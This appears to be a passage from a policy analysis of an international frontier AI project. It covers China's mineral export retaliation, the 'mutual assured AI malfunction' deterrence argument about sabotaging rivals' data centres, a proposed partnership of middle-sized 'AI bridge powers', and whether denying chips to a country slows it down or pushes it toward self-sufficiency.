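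China's retaliation clearly affected American export policy, because the rule on subsidiaries was part of the truce. It is less clear that the rare-earth controls led the US to allow H200 sales to China. Nvidia had been lobbying for sales to China, and Trump may have wanted the 25 per cent of the proceeds that the government was to receive.

China can still threaten to restrict mineral exports. In November 2026, it extended the pause on its rare-earth controls only until 10 January 2027, and the pause on its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports only until 27 January. Its general licensing rules and its ban on supplies for American military use remain in force.

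An international AI project would give China more governments to pressure. China might stop supplying rare earths to Japan and South Korea while promising Germany that nothing would change if it stayed out of the chip controls. Members could agree in advance to share their rare earth stocks, but each would be tempted to make its own deal when its factories ran short. A larger project would control more chokepoints, but without an agreement of this kind it would also have more members who might give in.

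Retaliatory limits on minerals probably lose force sooner than chip controls do. Users can often stockpile minerals or use less of them, and governments tend to find new deposits once they have a strong reason to look, as the Soviet Union did with uranium. Learning to make advanced chips is harder. But a new mine and refinery may take years to open, and the project might need its lead during those years. Stockpiling minerals before imposing any controls would be sensible.

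### The threat of sabotage

A country that cannot catch up might try to slow the leader down. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the great powers can already do this to each other. It calls the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument starts from the fear that one state might build AI capable of dominating all the others. A rival that saw this coming would treat it as a threat to its survival. It might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs. If those failed, it could attack the power supply of data centres, or bomb the data centres themselves. Since every state knows that its rivals can do this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They suggest that states make this deterrence more stable by stating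 clearly what would provoke an attack and building data centres far from cities.

An international project with a monopoly on frontier AI would look very much like a bid for dominance, at least to the countries it excluded. It would also be easier to attack in some ways than several separate companies, because most of the best chips would be in a few places. If the project led by nine months and an attack stopped its work for six, it would lose two-thirds of its lead.

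But an attack on data centres in several allied countries could start a war with all of them, which is a stronger deterrent than a company could offer. The excluded country would also have to know when to act. Its spies might see a new data centre in satellite images, but they could easily miss a better algorithm or a sudden increase in the amount of research the AI was doing. If the country waited for clear evidence, the project might already have finished the work or copied its model to other sites, but acting on weak evidence might start a war over an ordinary training run.

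The project could reduce the temptation to sabotage it by giving excluded countries less to fear. Suppose a government's expected loss from the project is 300, and sabotage would halve the project's chance of success but lead to retaliation that does 100 in damage. Sabotage would then prevent a loss of 150, which is more than the government would lose to retaliation. If a credible share of the profits and a promise of safety reduced the expected loss to 150, sabotage would prevent a loss of only 75, and the government would do better to leave the project alone. MacAskill's benefits for countries in good standing might therefore protect the project as well as reward countries that stop frontier training. But China would find such promises harder to believe if its chips were cut off.

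### A rival project of middle-sized countries

Excluded countries could also pool their resources. Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and some computing power but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. They think these countries must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese AI, whose suppliers could cut them off, or use less AI and become weaker.

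Pooling makes sense because training a model costs the same however many people later use it. If ten countries each trained their own model for $3 billion, they would spend $30 billion on ten similar models. Together, they could train one such model for $3 billion or spend the full $30 billion on a far larger one. Each country's cost of running the finished model would still rise with its number of users.

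The plan relies heavily on European computers. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and Abecassis and colleagues expect five large EU centres to have at least 100,000 each by 2027, for a total of about 524,000. The newest chips are several times as fast as an H100, so the total might well exceed a million H100-equivalents, but OpenAI was already using 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The centres would also have to work together over long distances, which is possible for some training but less efficient than using one large site.

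Abecassis and colleagues accept that the partnership could not match American or Chinese spending in the short term. They want it to concentrate instead on a few promising methods and on making AI reliable enough for hospitals, banks and governments. They cite DeepSeek and the French company Mistral as developers that got fairly close to the frontier for less money. This approach might produce useful models, but European companies have lagged even when chips were freely available, which suggests that it is hard to do.

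Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading computing cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. These estimates already look too low, since Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle cost about $35 billion. The researchers warn that their figures are unreliable, and mention that Anthropic's chief executive had expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, compared with their projection of $1.1 billion.

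The partnership would be most vulnerable in its supply of chips. Abecassis and colleagues say in their notes that having enough compute means, in practice, having American chips, and that their plan assumes continued access to them. An international project that included the United States could withdraw that access. It could also draw away many of the partnership's best potential members, since MacAskill's founding group includes countries such as Germany, Japan and South Korea. France, India and the other excluded countries would have much less to pool.

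If the Netherlands and South Korea joined the partnership instead, it would have a strong bargaining position. The Netherlands has ASML, and South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which American chip companies need. The two groups might then agree to supply each other, or they might cut each other off and both end up with fewer chips. To gain this influence, the partnership would have to recruit both countries before the project did.

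Countries without a project of their own could use Chinese open models. These are cheap, and a supplier cannot switch off a downloaded copy. But Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to stop companies from releasing open models once those models have dangerous abilities, which would leave users further behind. Singh reports that some Chinese developers also fear an American ban on downloading and using their models.

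### Does denial slow a country down or make it self-sufficient?

Denying chips to a country probably slows its AI developers at first, because they have fewer chips, and helps its chipmakers later. The shortage gives domestic chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and those customers pay for new factories and help fix the chips' software. DeepSeek's planned move to Huawei chips in 2027 would come about five years after the first export controls.

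How long the first effect lasts depends on how far behind the excluded country starts and how fast its supply can grow. The table shows how many years the country would need to close a fivefold or fifteenfold gap if compute in the countries outside its reach grows 2.6-fold a year, the world's recent rate. Fivefold is the ratio between Abecassis and colleagues' figures for the United States and China, and fifteenfold is closer to Epoch AI's ownership figures.

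| Growth of the excluded country's compute each year | Years to close a fivefold gap | Years to close a fifteenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 11 | 19 |
| 3.5-fold | 5 | 9 |
| 4-fold | 4 | 6 |

These growth rates are only illustrations, and a rate of 2.6-fold or less would never close the gap. China would find 4-fold growth difficult to sustain without better chipmaking machines and much more memory. Even at that rate, denial would hold it back for several years. The main danger to the project comes later, when the excluded country might have a large chip industry that no longer depends on anyone the project can influence.

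Cutting off a country's supply of foreign chips gives it more reason to make its own, while denying it chipmaking machines makes it less able to. A project could therefore sell an excluded country some older chips but refuse it advanced lithography machines. Domestic chipmakers would have fewer customers and poor equipment, and the country might stay dependent on foreign chips for longer. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that selling more chips to China benefits the United States, but Nvidia profits from those sales, and every chip sold also adds to what Chinese developers can do now.

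A complete cut-off would also be hard for a project to reverse. Once Chinese developers have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips, they may not return to Nvidia when the controls end, and they would have good reason to fear another cut-off. Threatening to cut a country off may therefore influence it more than actually doing so, as long as the country has not already begun to prepare.

Whether a few years' delay is worth this drawback depends on when advanced AI arrives. Negele and colleagues think AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. If a project cut off a country's chip supply in 2028 and reached AGI in 2031, it would probably still have most of its advantage in compute. If AGI took until 2040, the excluded country would have had twelve years to build its own supply.
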